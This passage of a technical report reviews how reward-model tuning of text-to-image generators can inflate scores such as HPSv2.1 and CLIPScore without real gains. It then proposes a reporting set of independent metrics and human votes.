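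SRPO, Shen and colleagues' own method, rewards the difference between a picture's HPSv2.1 scores under two versions of the prompt, one with a desired word such as "realistic" and one with an undesired word. A bias that raises both scores equally cancels out. With SRPO, the ordinary HPSv2.1 score did not change, while the share of excellent pictures rose more than fivefold.

The drops are less certain than SRPO's gain. The drop from 5.3 to 3.1 per cent is nearly 4 standard errors if the five ratings of each picture are independent, but only 1.7 if they always agree. Shen and colleagues also wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and another team might have tuned them better.

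Other cases rely on automatic judges or on the researchers' own inspection. When *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained a generator on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. Ban and colleagues tuned the generator Ideogram 4 on a preference reward and a reward for readable text, with no reward for faithfulness. They tried two preference rewards, and the tuned generator lost to the untuned one with both, winning 33.4 per cent of comparisons with PickScore and 26.6 per cent with their own model of 5 million votes. Gemini judged these comparisons, and GPT-5.4 also favoured the untuned version. But the two judges disagreed about which reward had worked better on FLUX.2, so one automatic judge isn't enough to settle a close comparison.

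A held-out score can sometimes help detect when training is going wrong. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the held-out PickScore rose with the training reward at first. Later it levelled off or fell, and the generator began adding unrequested people and drifting towards an anime style. Plotting a held-out score for every saved checkpoint is therefore worthwhile, although PickScore may miss the problem when the reward is HPSv2.1, according to Shen and colleagues' results.

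Training on a faithfulness score carries the opposite risk. When Hong, Kao and colleagues tuned the generator Janus-Pro on an object detector's scores, its aesthetic and preference scores fell. Tuning it on the Human Preference Score instead lowered measures of composition and consistency. But on WISE, a benchmark of world knowledge, both tuned models beat the original on consistency, realism and aesthetics. Training on one score therefore doesn't always lower the others, and the effect can depend on the prompts.

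### Training on CLIP similarity itself

If CLIPScore measured faithfulness well, training on it should make pictures more faithful. The little evidence available is discouraging, but weaker than it first looks.

Shen and colleagues tried plain CLIP as the reward for SRPO and concluded that improvements "remain limited", which they attribute to CLIP not being trained on human preferences. Their evidence is example pictures rather than ratings, and they were looking for realism and detail, which CLIP similarity isn't meant to measure.

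Yuan and colleagues ran a more direct test. For each prompt and masked picture, they generated 16 ways to fill the gap, and used the fills with the highest and lowest CLIPScore as the chosen and rejected images for direct preference optimisation. A control run used random pairs. These are the CLIPScores on two benchmarks, on the scale of 100 times the cosine:

| Training pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
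|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 26.415 | 27.337 | 26.244 | 27.103 |
| Random | 26.441 | 27.631 | 26.239 | 27.078 |
| Chosen by CLIPScore | 26.461 | 27.710 | 26.233 | 27.072 |

CLIPScore did not rise on FLUX.1 Fill. It rose on BrushNet, but most of that rise also appeared with random pairs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore is not a reliable evaluator, because a good score should rise in a model trained on that score's choices.

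A light training run could produce the same result. Tuning FLUX.1 Fill on pairs chosen by PickScore raised PickScore by only 0.014 points on BrushBench, so these runs hardly changed that model by any measure. Much of each picture was also fixed, which limits how far a score for the whole picture can move. Yuan and colleagues' final version of FLUX.1 Fill, tuned on pairs chosen by a combination of scores, gained 0.19 and 0.71 points of CLIPScore on the two benchmarks. CLIPScore therefore had room to rise, and the lack of a rise in the earlier run is weak evidence against using it.

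Optimising harder for CLIPScore can raise the score without producing images people prefer, as LAFITE suggests. Combining CLIPScore with other rewards doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Ban and colleagues tested a recipe that combines it with PickScore and HPSv2, and adds rewards for object checks and readable text at some stages. The resulting FLUX.2 model won only 29.0 per cent of comparisons with the untuned model. This result doesn't show how much CLIPScore contributed to the poor performance, but a rise in CLIPScore after such training would not be independent evidence of improvement.

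### A reporting set for three aims

A measure is independent of the tuning only if developers did not use it as a reward, to choose or filter the training data, or to pick the checkpoint. Shared training data or a shared model family can also compromise independence. PickScore, for example, was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it is not fully independent of generators tuned on that dataset. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) handled this problem well in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. They trained generators on corrections from a Qwen model, and the official judge for their main benchmark is also a Qwen model, so they added a judge from the InternVL family and GenEval's object detectors.

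The same work shows why a faithfulness score needs companion measures. The researchers told the Qwen model to add sunset light to every corrected prompt. With two older training methods, the share of SD3.5-M's pictures that showed a sunset rose from 2.2 to over 80 per cent. Asking questions about the original prompt would not reveal this, because a sunset doesn't contradict "four brown monkeys". Evaluators have to check for unrequested changes separately, for example by counting sunsets, added people and stray text before and after tuning.

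| Aim of the tuning | Main measure | Independent check | Question for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Soft-TIFA with stored expected answers | VQAScore with a model from another family | Which picture matches the prompt better? |
| Appearance | An aesthetic score kept out of training | A separate quality score that looks for distortions | Which picture looks better? (prompt hidden) |
| Overall preference | A learned preference score trained on other people's votes | A vision-language judge that sees each pair in both orders | Which picture would you choose for this prompt? |

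Marjit and colleagues' DynEval could be the distortion check, because it scores image quality separately from faithfulness by asking about each object in the picture. CLIPScore can stay in the set as a check for missing objects, since it takes little compute. For the human sample, about 200 prompts with one untied vote each give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent. The prompts should be a random sample from the full test, and the raters shouldn't know which model made which picture.

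When two faithfulness scores disagree, averaging them hides the reason. The evaluator should sort the prompts by the kind of detail they specify and have people inspect the pictures on which the scores moved in opposite directions. If Soft-TIFA rises on counts and VQAScore doesn't, inspecting a few dozen pictures will usually show whether the counts improved. The random sample is still necessary because both scores can be wrong in the same way.

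People's votes should decide whether appearance has improved, since automatic scores often miss broken objects and reward saturated colours. If a preference score rises and the votes don't, the evaluator should report that the test found no preference gain and repeat the vote with an earlier checkpoint, which may have been better. If the votes rise and the preference score doesn't, the evaluator should still report a gain, and the separate questions about matching and looks can help explain it.
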